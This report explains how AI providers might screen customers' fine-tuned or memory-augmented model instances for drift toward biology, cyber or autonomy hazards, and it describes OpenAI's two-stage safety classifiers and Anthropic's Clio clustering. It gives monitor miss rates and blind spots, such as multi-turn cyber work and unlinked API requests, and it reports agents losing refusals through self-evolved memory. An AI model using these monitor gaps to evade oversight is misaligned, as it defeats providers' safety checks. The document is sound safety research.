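# Monitoring what customers use adapted AI models for, as a way to find deployments drifting toward hazardous domains

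## Adapted AI models and the need for a cheap first check

Companies that sell access to large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, serve many customers from a small number of models. Before release, the developer tests each model for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone build a biological weapon. Customers then train the model further on their own examples, connect it to their files and software, and let it store notes on past work. After some months, a customer's system may differ a good deal from the one the developer tested. Usage monitoring is one possible way to find the systems that have changed in dangerous ways. The provider classifies each customer's conversations by subject and task, tracks how the mix changes over time, and picks out customers whose use is moving toward biology, hacking or unsupervised operation so that their systems can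 be tested.

In cloud computing, a *tenant* is a customer that shares a service with others but keeps its data separate. Here it means a customer organisation or individual user with its own separate use of a provider's model. An *adapted instance* is the model as one tenant runs it, plus any training, memory, documents, instructions or tools the tenant has added. Microsoft's *Architectural approaches for AI and machine learning in multitenant solutions*, a guide for software architects, describes three arrangements: a separate model for each tenant, one model shared by all tenants, and a shared model that the provider tunes further for each tenant. Instances can differ even when tenants share the same model, because much of the adaptation happens outside the model.

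### How an instance comes to differ

A language model's behaviour depends first on its weights, the billions of numbers set during training. Fine-tuning changes the weights by continuing training on examples the tenant supplies, such as past support tickets with good answers, until the model reproduces the pattern. The other common adaptations keep the weights fixed and change what the model reads or what it can act on.

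With retrieval, software searches the tenant's private documents for passages relevant to a request and adds them to the model's input. A post on Microsoft's Foundry blog, *Beyond the Model* (vytran, 2025), gives the commercial reason: a general model lacks information about the customer's business and may invent answers without access to the customer's data. Memory also adds text to the input, but the text comes from earlier sessions. *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) compares two memory designs for agents (models that carry out multi-step tasks). Agent Workflow Memory uses a fixed store of experience collected in advance. ReasoningBank evaluates the agent's performance after every task and adds selected lessons to the store, so the agent's behaviour keeps changing in deployment even though the underlying model stays the same.

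A saved skill is a reusable procedure that an agent derives from the record of a finished task. Tools are programs the model can call, such as a web browser or a code interpreter, and some agents write their own. *Cumulative and Audited Guardrail Tool Evolution for LLM Agent Safety* (2026) sorts research on self-changing agents into four directions, according to whether the model's parameters (its weights), memory, tools or workflow change. Workflow means the order of steps and the division of work among several agents. Changes to memory, tools or workflow leave the weights unchanged.

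Several of these changes can happen without anyone at the tenant deciding to make them. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), a survey, lists recent work on "policy drift", in which stored experience alters how an agent acts, and on "library drift", in which a growing skill library sends tasks down different paths. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026) argues that risk accumulates in tool libraries because a dangerous tool that proves useful persists, and individually safe tools can become dangerous in combination. An administrator can delete a tool, so the argument applies best to libraries that nobody prunes.

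### Why a test of the base model may not cover the copies

Developers accept that pre-release tests have limits. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* treats a one-time capability test as a lower bound on what may emerge in real use, because techniques for getting more out of a model keep improving. METR, which evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities, compared twelve companies' published safety policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) and noted that fine-tuning, better prompts, agent software and tools can all substantially increase a model's capabilities. METR also quotes an OpenAI rule that enabling fine-tuning on an existing model can make its earlier safety report no longer applicable.

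A good test of the base model can account for some of what customers will add. Several developers whose policies METR compared have committed to testing with fine-tuning, with tools, and with versions that rarely refuse. But such a test covers only the additions its designers thought of and could obtain. It cannot include a pharmaceutical company's unpublished laboratory protocols, or the procedures a security firm's agent has accumulated over a year of work.

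The clearest measurements so far concern refusals. In *SafeGene* (2026), ordinary fine-tuning on harmless tasks raised the average success rate of attempts to get harmful output from 32.21% to 39.91% across five families of models. Memory can have the same effect without training. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) describes a coding agent whose refusal rate on harmful instructions fell by 45% once it used strategies distilled from its own experience, while the attack success rate rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) write that most well-intentioned developers probably do not know that fine-tuning has this effect. They also found that trivial changes to the fine-tuning set-up caused surprising variation in safety results, which is a reason not to rely on a test of one tenant's copy to judge another's.

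These figures measure what an instance is willing to do. Losing its refusals does not make an instance more skilled, and a developer that already tested a version without refusals has seen that level of skill. But the instance has lost a safeguard that the decision to release the model may have relied on. Finding out whether adaptation also makes an instance more capable requires different experiments. Existing tests of saved skills leave a related gap. According to *Practice Makes Unsafe* (2026), they score a prompt or skill file as supplied and don't check whether a skill saved during one task is unsafe when the agent applies it to a later one.

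### What it would cost to test everyone

Testing every adapted instance as thoroughly as the base model would be expensive. The EvalEval Coalition, a group working on shared evaluation data, collected evaluation prices in *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026). One run of MLE-Bench, in which an agent enters 75 machine-learning competitions, costs about $5,500. One run of PaperBench, in which an agent must replicate twenty research papers from scratch, costs about $9,500. Agents' scores vary from run to run, so a reliable estimate requires several, and eight runs of PaperBench cost more than $75,000.

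A hypothetical provider, used as the example from here on, has 10,000 tenants. Of these, 100 have instances with a *material capability gain*, an increase in dangerous ability large enough to change a safety decision, but the provider does not know which 100. Running PaperBench once on every instance would cost $95 million, and running it eight times on each would cost $760 million. PaperBench is relevant to only one kind of hazard, the automation of AI research, and the instances would keep changing after the test.

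Ben Cottier notes in the talk *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence* that the price of a fixed level of AI ability falls over time, but still expects thorough and timely evaluation of new capabilities to cost perhaps millions of dollars a year. Some costs have little to do with computing. Chris Canal, who runs the testing company EquiStamp, told Axios (*The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, 2026) that a harder cybersecurity test would require buying unpublished software vulnerabilities at $50,000 to $100,000 each. Some testers also now get only days with a new model, when they used to get weeks.

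Running a cut-down version of the test on everyone would work well for benchmarks made of fixed questions. The EvalEval Coalition cites reductions of 100 to 200 times that left the ranking of models almost unchanged. For agents, the best reductions are between 2 and 3.5 times, which would still leave the invented provider paying at least $27 million for its single round. Cheap tests of agents also underestimate what they can do, which is the more dangerous kind of error. In *More compute, more capability*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) varied how many tokens (fragments of words) its test agents could process. On a simulated network attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours, no model succeeded with fewer than 30 million tokens. On narrower cyber tasks, raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the length of task leading models could handle from roughly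 2 hours of human work to 14. A tenant's instance that fails a cheap test may therefore have run out of tokens rather than lacked the ability.

### Screening first, testing second

The alternative is to work in two steps. A *screen* is a cheap check that the provider runs on all tenants. A *full test* is the expensive evaluation of dangerous capability, which the provider runs only on the instances selected by the screen. A *flag* is a screen result that makes a tenant a candidate for the full test.

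Developers already use a similar first check on their own models. Under Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a new frontier model gets a full "critical capability assessment" before its first external deployment. For later versions, Google first runs a lighter "material capability change assessment", based on facts such as the model's size and its scores on general benchmarks. It repeats the full assessment only if the version has meaningfully new capabilities that could undermine the earlier case for accepting the model's risks. G42, an AI company whose policy METR quotes, starts with preliminary benchmarks and evaluates a model in depth when those cannot rule out a hazardous skill.

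Google runs its light check after one of its own training runs, so it knows when a check is due. A provider may get no similar signal when a tenant connects a new document store or lets its agent accumulate skills. Usage records are an attractive screen because many providers already hold them, although some customers have contracts under which the provider keeps no conversations. The publicly documented systems that classify conversations are mostly used to study how people use AI or to catch misuse. Choosing instances for capability testing would be a new use, and evidence that the systems work well for their current purposes does not necessarily show that they would work for this one.

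### Biology, cyber and autonomy

METR found that the three most common threats in company policies are help with biological weapons, cyberattacks, and the automation of AI research. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* tracks the same three categories, with chemical weapons added to the first.

In biology, the central concern is a model that lets people with modest training do what now takes an expert. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has a threshold for systems that can significantly help people with a background such as an undergraduate science degree make and deploy chemical or biological weapons capable of catastrophic damage. A higher threshold covers novel weapons. OpenAI's middle tier for biology and chemistry is close to Anthropic's lower threshold.

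A model reaches OpenAI's middle tier for cyber if it removes bottlenecks for small groups, either by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets or by automating the discovery and exploitation of useful vulnerabilities. The top tier requires working attacks on many hardened real-world systems without human help. Anthropic's current table of thresholds has no separate row for cyber, so not every developer lists even this familiar category separately.

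Autonomy is the most loosely defined of the three terms. It covers the ability to carry out long tasks without supervision, to do AI research, and to evade human control. Google sets thresholds for research automation and stealth, and Anthropic sets them for automated research and for misaligned systems with access to sensitive assets. OpenAI sets them for "loss of control", but calls its tiers outside self-improvement exploratory. Because a model can work autonomously on any subject, from accounting to chemistry, checking use against a list of topics will not detect autonomy.

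A screen built on these categories misses the risks they leave out. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) graded twelve company frameworks, and most scored close to zero for commitments to identify previously unknown risks.

### A change in use, a gain in capability, and misuse

*Hazardous drift* is a change in an adapted instance toward dangerous capability in biology, cyber or autonomy. A shift in what the tenant asks for is a possible sign of drift, and misuse is separate from both. Any of the three can occur without the others.

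If a translation agency wins a contract with a publisher of virology journals, half of its conversations with the model may be about viruses within a month. The agency's use has changed, but the work is legitimate, and its instance is still the unmodified base model, no more capable than before.

A software company has used its instance from the start to look for security flaws in the company's own products. The company then connects it to a debugger and a library of saved procedures, and the instance begins to produce working exploits for flaws it could previously only describe. The topic and the defensive purpose haven't changed, so the mix of topics doesn't reflect the gain in capability.

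Misuse can occur without a shift in use or a gain in capability. For example, a fraudster might open an account with the standard model and use it only to write letters to investors in a company that does not exist.

A usage-based screen flags the translation agency but can miss the software company, which is the one the full test is meant to find. The method therefore depends on how often the two changes occur together.

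### Counting hits and misses

Three measures describe how well a screen works. *Sensitivity* is the fraction of true cases that it flags. *Specificity* is the fraction of non-cases that it does not flag. *Precision* is the fraction of its flags that are true cases. Suppose, for illustration, that the invented provider's screen has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 95%.

| | Material capability gain | No material gain | Total |
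|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 80 | 495 | 575 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 9,405 | 9,425 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Sensitivity is 80 out of 100, and specificity is 9,405 out of 9,900, or 95%. Precision is 80 out of 575, or about 14%, so roughly six of every seven flagged tenants have no material gain. Precision is low because true cases are rare, so the 495 tenants flagged wrongly far outnumber the 80 flagged correctly. Raising sensitivity to 90% would lift precision only to about 15%, while raising specificity to 99% would lift it to about 45%.

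Low precision is tolerable if a false flag leads to nothing worse than an unnecessary test. At the PaperBench price, testing each of the 575 flagged instances once would cost about $5.5 million, compared with $95 million for testing every tenant, and would find up to 80 of the 100 cases. The same number of tenants chosen at random would include about six. The other 20 cases are among the 9,425 tenants without a flag, or about one in 470, so the provider could run several hundred full tests on that group before finding one.

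## Topic, task and intent: what can be read from a conversation

A provider that screens tenants by usage must label each conversation before it can tell that a tenant is moving toward biology. A label can describe the conversation's topic, the type of task or the user's intent.

*Topic* is what a conversation is about, such as influenza, tax law or network security. *Task type* is what the user asks the model to do, such as explain something, translate a document, find the fault in an experiment or write a working program. *Intent* is what the user wants the result for. For example, a request to improve the yield of a virus culture has virology as its topic and troubleshooting a laboratory method as its task type, but the user could want the result for a vaccine, a doctoral thesis or a weapon. Topic and task type, but not intent, make up the conversation's *usage domain*, which is what the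 screen counts.

A conversation's wording is evidence of its topic, and the request and response are evidence of the type of task. Intent depends on who the user is and what they do afterwards, and a transcript is rarely enough to establish either. In *Clio*, Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024) describe a system that Anthropic built to summarise and group conversations. They distinguish errors that better models might remove, such as misread slang, from limits inherent in the approach, which include the difficulty of determining intent. Users can misstate their purpose or spread a harmful project over requests to several models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) similarly warns that a user can combine individually permissible steps across sessions, accounts and products into a harmful whole.

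OpenAI changed its safety training partly because intent is hard to judge. Its earlier models learned to comply or refuse based on what the user seemed to want. According to the GPT-5 system card, this yes-or-no decision works badly for *dual-use* requests, where the same help can serve a legitimate or a harmful purpose. A general answer may be safe when a detailed one would not be. OpenAI therefore focused GPT-5's training on whether the answer itself was safe, and observed better safety than with its older model o3, especially on dual-use prompts. An answer's level of detail, at least, can be assessed from the text.

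Some evidence of intent builds up over time. OpenAI may act against an account that shows signs of malicious intent or a pattern of escalation, such as repeated attempts to chain exploits together. Detecting such evidence takes many conversations from one account, so it can't be used to label a single conversation.

### Four hard cases

| Tenant | Topic | Task type | Intent | What could confirm the intent |
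|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccine company | Virology | Troubleshooting experiments | Making a vaccine | Checks on the company and its project |
| Penetration-testing firm | Cybersecurity | Finding flaws, writing exploits | Testing a client's defences | The client's written permission |
| Thriller writer | Toxicology, within a novel | Writing fiction | Selling a book | Perhaps a publishing contract |
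| Coding customer | Machine learning | Having agents train other models | Improving a product | Usually the customer's own account of its business |

The vaccine company's conversations are easy to label by topic and task, and the labels look alarming. OpenAI lists troubleshooting a respiratory virus experiment as an example of help it withholds from ordinary users. Organisations that need such help can apply to OpenAI's Trusted Access for Biology Research programme, which verifies the institution and reviews its planned use. The model will do more for approved organisations, but monitoring continues. The evidence of the company's good intent comes from its application, and its conversations may look exactly the same before and after it applies.

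Even OpenAI's own models have had difficulty telling harmless requests from hazardous ones by text alone. In OpenAI's test of harmless biology requests, GPT-5.4 wrongly refused about 30%, while GPT-5.6 Sol, the most capable of the models OpenAI released together in July 2026, refused about 1%. But the share of safe responses to dual-use biology requests fell from 95.5% for GPT-5.4 to 91.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

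The company's good intentions matter less when screening for capability than when investigating misuse. An instance connected to a virology laboratory's protocols may be better at hazardous work, whoever runs it. The biology label is correct and may point to an instance worth testing. Intent becomes important later, when the provider decides how to respond to the result.

A penetration-testing firm breaks into its clients' systems, with their permission, to find weaknesses before criminals do. OpenAI lets people use its models to help look for vulnerabilities in code, but treats long autonomous vulnerability research and chained attacks on other people's live systems as potentially dangerous. A classifier can recognise a chained attack from the sequence of steps, but not whether the target's owner agreed to it, because that permission is in a contract the model may never have been given.

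OpenAI again relies on vetting. In Daybreak Blue, a configuration for approved defenders, GPT-6 Astra completed 92% of requests for proof-of-concept exploits (code showing that an attacker could use a flaw), compared with 2.4% under the standard safeguards. Whether the model completes such a request therefore depends largely on what OpenAI knows about the customer. Vetting can fail too, and OpenAI counts stolen accounts and work outside the approved scope among the risks from trusted users.

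Even the topic of the thriller writer's conversation is uncertain, because a chapter in which a chemist poisons a reservoir concerns both toxicology and a novel. A classifier that allows only one label per conversation loses one of these facts. Recording toxicology as the topic and fiction as the task type keeps both.

The safety classifiers that Tamkin and colleagues examined missed some concerning fiction and flagged some harmless fiction. They flagged only 60% of conversations in a group about writing extremely violent and sexual novels, and 31% in a group about unrestricted role-play on sensitive themes, although a separate model had rated both groups as concerning. They also wrongly flagged conversations about the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons creatures. None of these conversations were about biology, so the rates would not carry over to a novel with a poisoning plot, but there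 is no obvious reason why fictional biology should be easier to classify.

Unlike the vaccine company, the coding customer works on a topic that doesn't look hazardous. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that software engineering accounts for nearly half of all agent actions on the company's public API. OpenAI's topic filters cover biology and chemistry, and cybersecurity, but an agent can train a language model without touching any of these subjects. The customer's intent is ordinary too, yet automated AI research is one of the three threats that most developers' safety policies list.

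Only the task type separates this customer from thousands of other software companies. Monitors could look for the tasks that OpenAI uses to test its models for AI self-improvement: debugging failed research experiments, speeding up the low-level code that runs on AI chips, making a small language model train faster, and designing further training for an existing model. OpenAI chose these tasks to measure its own models, and using them to label customers' sessions would be new.

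### How a two-stage monitor works

A *topical classifier* assigns a conversation to a category fixed in advance. To build one for biology, developers collect examples inside and outside the category, then train the classifier to give higher scores to the first group. They also choose a threshold above which a score counts as "biology". Lowering the threshold flags more of the relevant conversations but also more irrelevant ones. Running the classifier takes little compute because it produces a score rather than a written argument.

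OpenAI's monitoring in this area began with biology and chemistry. CADE's *OpenAI deploys new safeguards for AI models to curb biothreat risks* describes a monitor for the 2025 models o3 and o4-mini that detected prompts about dangerous materials and instructed the models to withhold risky advice. Comparable attention to cybersecurity came later. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), published in March, describes the company's first general-purpose model with safeguards for "High" cyber capability, the level below "Critical" in its framework. By July, with GPT-5.6, OpenAI was using a common two-stage design for both domains:

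1. A fast topical classifier scans the messages in every conversation and determines whether they relate to biology and chemistry or to cybersecurity.
2. On the larger models, OpenAI adds activation classifiers, which use the numbers that the model computes internally while producing a response. A positive result from any classifier sends the material to the second stage.
3. A slower language model, the "safety reasoner", compares the response with a taxonomy of threats and decides which category it belongs to, if any.
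4. If the category counts as high-risk, the system blocks the response.

The first stage exists mainly to save money and time. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025), a report on two freely available models similar to the safety reasoner, explains that reasoning through a written policy takes too much computing to apply easily to all content on a platform. OpenAI therefore uses smaller classifiers to choose what the reasoner assesses. It also sometimes runs the reasoner in the background so that users don't have to wait. A usage screen could always run it in the background, because it doesn't need to stop a response while the user is reading it.

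For a usage screen, the first stage's results would be close to a count of conversations about biology. The second stage can separate a student's question about cell division from a request to modify a toxin, which is closer to identifying the type of task. But the first stage passes material on if any one of several classifiers flags it, which reduces misses but produces more false alarms. A provider that counted everything the first stage passed on would probably overstate how much biology its tenants do, and would have to correct the count for labelling errors.

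### How accurate the monitors are

In July 2026, OpenAI published figures for the *recall* (also called sensitivity) of the whole two-stage system on a set of test conversations.

| | Biology | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|
| Overall | 94.8% | 80.6% |
| Prompts | 87.7% | 74.9% |
| Responses | 89.7% | 79.8% |

The system missed about one in 20 of the biology cases and one in five of the cyber cases. OpenAI deliberately made the set difficult by mixing borderline conversations from real traffic with cases from its investigators and synthetic examples. Recall on typical traffic could therefore be quite different.

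The figures suggest that a case counts as caught when the system catches either the prompt or the response. If so, checking both helps in biology but does very little in cyber, where the overall miss rate is 19.4%, compared with 20.2% for responses alone. Most of the cyber cases that look harmless in the response must also look harmless in the prompt. One likely reason is that serious cyber work takes place over long sequences. OpenAI estimates that meaningful help to an attacker takes dozens to hundreds of turns, and any one of these may resemble normal debugging.

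The second stage can only catch what the topic filter passes on, so on these test cases the filter must have recognised at least 94.8% of the biology material and 80.6% of the cyber material. Its recall on routine material, such as a translated virology article, could be higher or lower.

OpenAI's table has no figure for precision, which could vary widely at the published recall. Suppose 1,000 out of a million conversations are high-risk. A monitor with 94.8% recall would then have a precision of about 9% if it wrongly flagged 1% of the other conversations, and about 49% if it wrongly flagged 0.1%.

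SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, measured both kinds of error in a test that scored refusals rather than labels. It gave GPT-6 Astra, with safeguards in place, biology requests that a model should refuse and harmless ones. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 82.9% of the harmful requests and answered 95.3% of the harmless ones, while GPT-5.6 Sol had refused 66.2% and answered 99%. The newer model, Astra, refused more of the harmful requests but also nearly five times as many harmless ones.

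### Agreement on labels

Labelling a conversation's topic is easier than making the judgements about harm that the monitors' test cases involve. Tamkin and colleagues generated 19,476 artificial conversations from known categories, and their system recovered the categories with 94% accuracy, compared with 5% for random guessing. Accuracy on real conversations is probably lower, because they are probably less tidy than ones generated to fit a category. A real user may ask about a rash and then about a spreadsheet.

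Accuracy falls when a model has to apply detailed rules. In a 2025 test, OpenAI gave models several content policies at once and compared their labels with reference labels it treated as correct. The larger of the two gpt-oss-safeguard models matched the reference on 46.3% of items and the smaller on 43.6%. OpenAI's internal safety reasoner matched it on 52.2%, and the general-purpose model gpt-5-thinking on 43.2%.

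These scores understate how often a model was right about individual policies, because it got credit for an item only if it was right about all of them. If there were ten policies and errors on them were independent, a model that was right about each policy 94% of the time would score about 54%. Even so, if a screen assigns many labels to each conversation, a good share of its records will probably contain at least one wrong label.

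The same safeguard models did better on two public collections of labelled messages, one tested with OpenAI's internal policies and the other with a short prompt. The OpenAI report gives F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, of around 83% on one collection and 79 to 80% on the other. OpenAI also observed that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still beat a model reasoning from a written policy. Collecting those examples may be worthwhile for a fixed category like biology, which a provider will need for years.

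The Clio paper reports a different kind of check, which measures how closely two automatic methods agree. Tamkin and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from June 2024, score a random sample of conversations from 1 to 5 for how concerning they seemed. They then grouped the conversations into clusters by content and compared each cluster's average score with the fraction of its conversations that Anthropic's safety classifiers had flagged. The correlation was 0.71, where 1 means that the two measures rise and fall exactly together.

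Squaring the correlation gives about 0.5, so roughly half of the variation between clusters in one measure corresponds to variation in the other. This moderate agreement applies to averages, so both methods can rate a cluster as fairly worrying while differing on which of its conversations are worrying. The researchers treated the model's scores as the truth for this comparison after finding them reliable in separate tests, but a mistake shared by both methods would count as agreement.

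The disagreements are more useful to a provider than the correlation. The classifiers wrongly flagged several clusters of harmless programming questions about security or networking. A tenant whose engineers spend a month setting up firewalls would produce many such conversations, and classifiers like these could make it appear to be moving toward hacking. The classifiers also wrongly flagged requests for help with résumés, perhaps because résumés contain so much personal information, and they often missed sexually explicit material when users asked to have it translated. Models have improved a great deal since 2024 and may no longer make these mistakes, but a provider would need to check for similar ones before relying on its labels.

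### Why autonomy is not a topic

Biology and cybersecurity have vocabularies that a topical classifier can learn, and autonomy has none. To detect it, a provider has to look at how the work happens:

- **Tool calls.** A tool call is a single use of a program by the model, such as running code or sending an email. The kinds of tools, and what could go wrong with them, show what the agent is able to affect.
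- **Length of unattended runs.** This is the time, or the number of actions, between one human input and the next.
- **Permissions.** Some agents need a person to approve each action, and others may act freely or hold passwords to important systems.
- **AI-research tasks.** These do leave traces in the text, and a task-type label can pick them out.

Anthropic's February 2026 study applied measures like the first three to real use. It drew on a random sample of 998,481 tool calls from the company's public API, through which customers' software uses its models. It also drew on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, where the company can follow a session from beginning to end.

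For the API sample, Anthropic had its model Claude rate each tool call from 1 to 10 for risk and for autonomy, using the instructions and conversation history as context. A low autonomy score meant the agent seemed to be following explicit human instructions. The researchers then grouped similar actions and averaged each group's scores. Routine checks on the health of computer systems scored 8.0 for autonomy and 1.1 for risk, and sending meeting reminders scored 7.6 and 1.7. Moving containers of metallic sodium around a laboratory scored 2.9 for autonomy and 4.8 for risk. A topic filter would flag the sodium task but miss the two routine tasks, where the agents worked more independently.

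In Claude Code, the study measured how long the agent worked before it finished, stopped to ask a question or was interrupted. The median was about 45 seconds and hardly changed over several months. But the 99.9th percentile, the duration that only one run in a thousand exceeded, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. It then fell somewhat as new users arrived. A screen that tracked only the length of each tenant's typical run would have missed the rise, so it should also record the longest runs.

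Anthropic found that new users let the agent act without approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have moved from approving each step to watching the agent and intervening when needed. A drop in approvals is therefore weak evidence that nobody is supervising the agent.

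On the API, 73% of tool calls appeared to have a human involved in some way, and 0.8% appeared irreversible. Human involvement was less common in complex work, at 67% of calls compared with 87% for the simplest tasks. Anthropic's manual checks found that Claude was nearly always right when it judged that no human was involved, but sometimes reported human involvement when there was none. Actual human involvement is therefore probably lower than these figures, and a screen using the same labels would tend to miss autonomous tenants more often than it wrongly flagged supervised ones.

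The measures have other weaknesses as tests of what an agent *can* do. A faster model finishes the same work sooner, so it appears less autonomous. Run length also rose smoothly across several model releases, whereas gains in ability alone should have produced jumps. Anthropic concludes that its models can handle more autonomy than users give them, so a rise in unattended work may only mean that a customer trusts the agent more.

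Context is also often missing. Some of the riskiest actions in the sample looked like attempts to steal data. Anthropic believes many were security tests, but it could not tell them apart from real attempts. It also could not see whether a person later reviewed an agent's work in the customer's own software.

For screening tenants, the most important limitation is that Anthropic cannot reliably link separate API requests into one session. It therefore analysed each tool call in isolation and could measure run length only in Claude Code. A later Anthropic study of that product covered about 400,000 sessions from some 235,000 people. But the length of unattended runs is largely unknown for companies that build their own agents on the API, which are among the most likely to have adapted instances. OpenAI has a narrower version of the same problem. Its monitor for agents acting outside their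 instructions can follow many customers' agents through a whole task, but it has to assess some API requests one at a time because they carry no lasting identifier.

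## How usage clustering works

*Usage clustering* sorts conversations without a preset list of topics. Software summarises each conversation, groups the summaries by similarity, and names the groups. This can reveal a tenant's hazardous activity that nobody thought to list. Topical classifiers, such as biology and cyber filters, may miss it because they find only the categories their developers chose in advance. The best-documented clustering system is Clio, which Anthropic described in December 2024 and renamed Anthropic Insights in August 2026. Most of the public technical detail comes from the 2024 paper by Tamkin and colleagues, so the models and prices given here are from that year.

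### One conversation, step by step

Suppose a technician at a vaccine company asks Claude why an influenza culture has yielded half as much virus since the laboratory changed its supplier of cells. Claude asks how old the new cells are and, after hearing the answer, suggests growing cells from both suppliers side by side. The technician then asks for a letter of complaint to the new supplier, and Claude writes it.

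Clio first extracts *facets*, which are attributes of the conversation. A simple program can compute some of them, such as the number of messages (six here). For others, a model reads the transcript and answers a question about it. Tamkin and colleagues used the small model Claude 3 Haiku and asked it, among other things, what the user's overall request was. They limited the answer to two sentences, banned names and other proper nouns, and told the model to "assume neither good nor bad faith". For the technician, the answer might be that the user wanted to find out why a virus culture yielded less after a change of cell supplier. This answer omits the letter and the names of the company and the supplier. When Anthropic staff checked summaries by hand, the most common error was omitting some of the requests in a long conversation on several subjects.

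A second model turns the summary into an *embedding*, a list of 768 numbers that gives it a position in an abstract space. Summaries with similar meanings get nearby positions, so the technician's summary is close to other questions about failing cell cultures and far from questions about mortgages. Which summaries count as similar depends on the question asked in the first step. A question about the topic would place the technician's summary near those of other virologists, while a question about prompting style might place it nearest to that of a novelist who writes prompts in a similar way.

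Clio then groups the embeddings with *k*-means, a standard clustering algorithm. The analyst picks the number of clusters, *k*, and the algorithm starts with that many provisional centres. It assigns every summary to its nearest centre, moves each centre to the average position of its summaries, and repeats until the assignments settle. The goal is to make the sum of ‖x − c(x)‖² small, where x is a summary's embedding and c(x) is the centre closest to it. Every conversation goes into exactly one cluster, even if it fits poorly. Tamkin and colleagues adjust *k* to the size of the dataset but keep the values secret, because anyone who knew them could estimate how much coordinated activity could occur without forming its own cluster.

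A larger model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, reads 50 random summaries from each cluster and the 50 closest summaries from outside it. It then writes a two-sentence description of the cluster and a name of up to ten words that distinguishes it from its neighbours. It might name the technician's cluster "Troubleshoot poor growth in cell and virus cultures".

A large run produces thousands of clusters, so Clio arranges them in a hierarchy. It embeds the clusters' names and descriptions, uses k-means again to form neighbourhoods of about 40 clusters, and has Claude propose broader categories for each neighbourhood. Claude then merges duplicates, assigns each cluster to the best-fitting category, and renames the categories to match their contents. The number of categories shrinks by roughly the same factor at each level. With n_base clusters at the bottom, n_top at the top and L levels, the factor is (n_top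 / n_base)^(1/(L−1)). For example, with 1,000 clusters, 10 top categories and three levels, the factor is one tenth and the middle level has 100 categories.

Analysts can browse the result as a tree or a map, but the upper levels lose information they need to screen for hazards. The technician's cluster might sit under "Solve problems in laboratory experiments", and that category under "Explain scientific concepts and conduct academic research", neither of which mentions the virus.

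In a real conversation from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot transcripts, a user asked how to reduce the load on graphics chips while fine-tuning a language model. Clio's lowest level placed the request under technical guidance on developing large language models. Its top-level category was "Explain concepts and solve problems across diverse fields", which also contained a question about whether things like money and beauty are metaphysically real. A provider looking for AI research among its tenants would therefore have to use the lowest-level categories.

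### Testing the clusters against known topics

Tamkin and colleagues made the artificial conversations on which Clio reached 94% accuracy by choosing 20 broad categories, such as financial planning, and having Claude invent subcategories, opening prompts and whole conversations in 15 languages. Accuracy was above 92% in every language. It fell to 84% on a second set of 19,488 transcripts about harmful or unethical subjects, such as making illegal drugs. The researchers attribute part of the drop to Claude's evasiveness, which affected both the summaries and the quality of the invented conversations, and part to overlap between the categories. The 84% figure is probably more relevant to a hazard screen.

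In this test, Clio formed the lowest-level clusters unaided, but the researchers then supplied the correct categories and had Claude assign each cluster to one. The 94% figure therefore measures how well the system sorts conversations into a known list, which is close to what a provider would do with hazard domains. When Clio also generated the categories, the results were mostly sensible, but it put many questions about geopolitics into a group about explaining complex topics and troubleshooting technology.

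Staff also checked each step on real conversations. They judged 96% of 200 summaries accurate. They also reviewed 5,904 cluster assignments and found that, on average, 3% of a cluster's conversations did not clearly belong there.

Claude models both wrote and summarised the synthetic test conversations, so the wording may have suited the system better than real users' wording would. Each test conversation also had only one intended topic. Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) estimates that about 10% of real Claude.ai conversations span several topics, and each of these still gets only one cluster. The test transcripts were chats, so the results may not apply to long agent sessions made up mostly of tool calls.

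Rare topics are a bigger problem for a screen. Suppose biology makes up 0.1% of a large tenant's conversations, and the 6% of conversations that the system misclassifies are spread evenly over the other 19 categories. The system then mislabels about 0.3% of non-biology conversations as biology, so biology's measured share is about 0.4%, four times the true figure. If the true share rose to 5%, the measured share would also be about 5%, because biology would lose about as many conversations to errors as it gained. A system with this error rate could detect a large rise but would measure a very small share poorly.

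### What it costs

Tamkin and colleagues estimated that a run costs $48.81 per 100,000 conversations, or about a twentieth of a cent each. Summarising the conversations with the small model accounts for $45 of that, naming the clusters for $3.75, and building the hierarchy for $0.06.

If each of the invented provider's 10,000 tenants has 200 conversations a week, the system has to process 2 million conversations a week. At the 2024 price, and assuming that cost grows in proportion to volume, this would cost about $976 a week, or $51,000 a year. A PaperBench run on one instance costs $9,500, so clustering all the tenants' conversations for a year would cost about as much as five such runs.

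The estimate assumes conversations of 1,000 tokens, roughly 750 words, but agent sessions can be far longer. If the average session were 100,000 tokens, the weekly cost at the same prices would be about $50,000, almost all of it for reading. The provider could shorten the transcripts first, for instance by omitting the contents of files the agent opened, but this might remove the evidence it is looking for. Each additional question about a conversation also adds to the cost.

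### Research runs and safety runs

Anthropic has used Clio in two ways, with different rules about whose conversations go in and what comes out.

| | Research runs in the 2024 paper | Safety runs |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations | Free and Pro users of Claude.ai | Claude.ai users and some API traffic |
| Clusters from few accounts | Dropped | Kept |
| Link back to accounts | No | Yes |
| Who sees the results | Analysts, who see only clusters | A small number of authorised staff |
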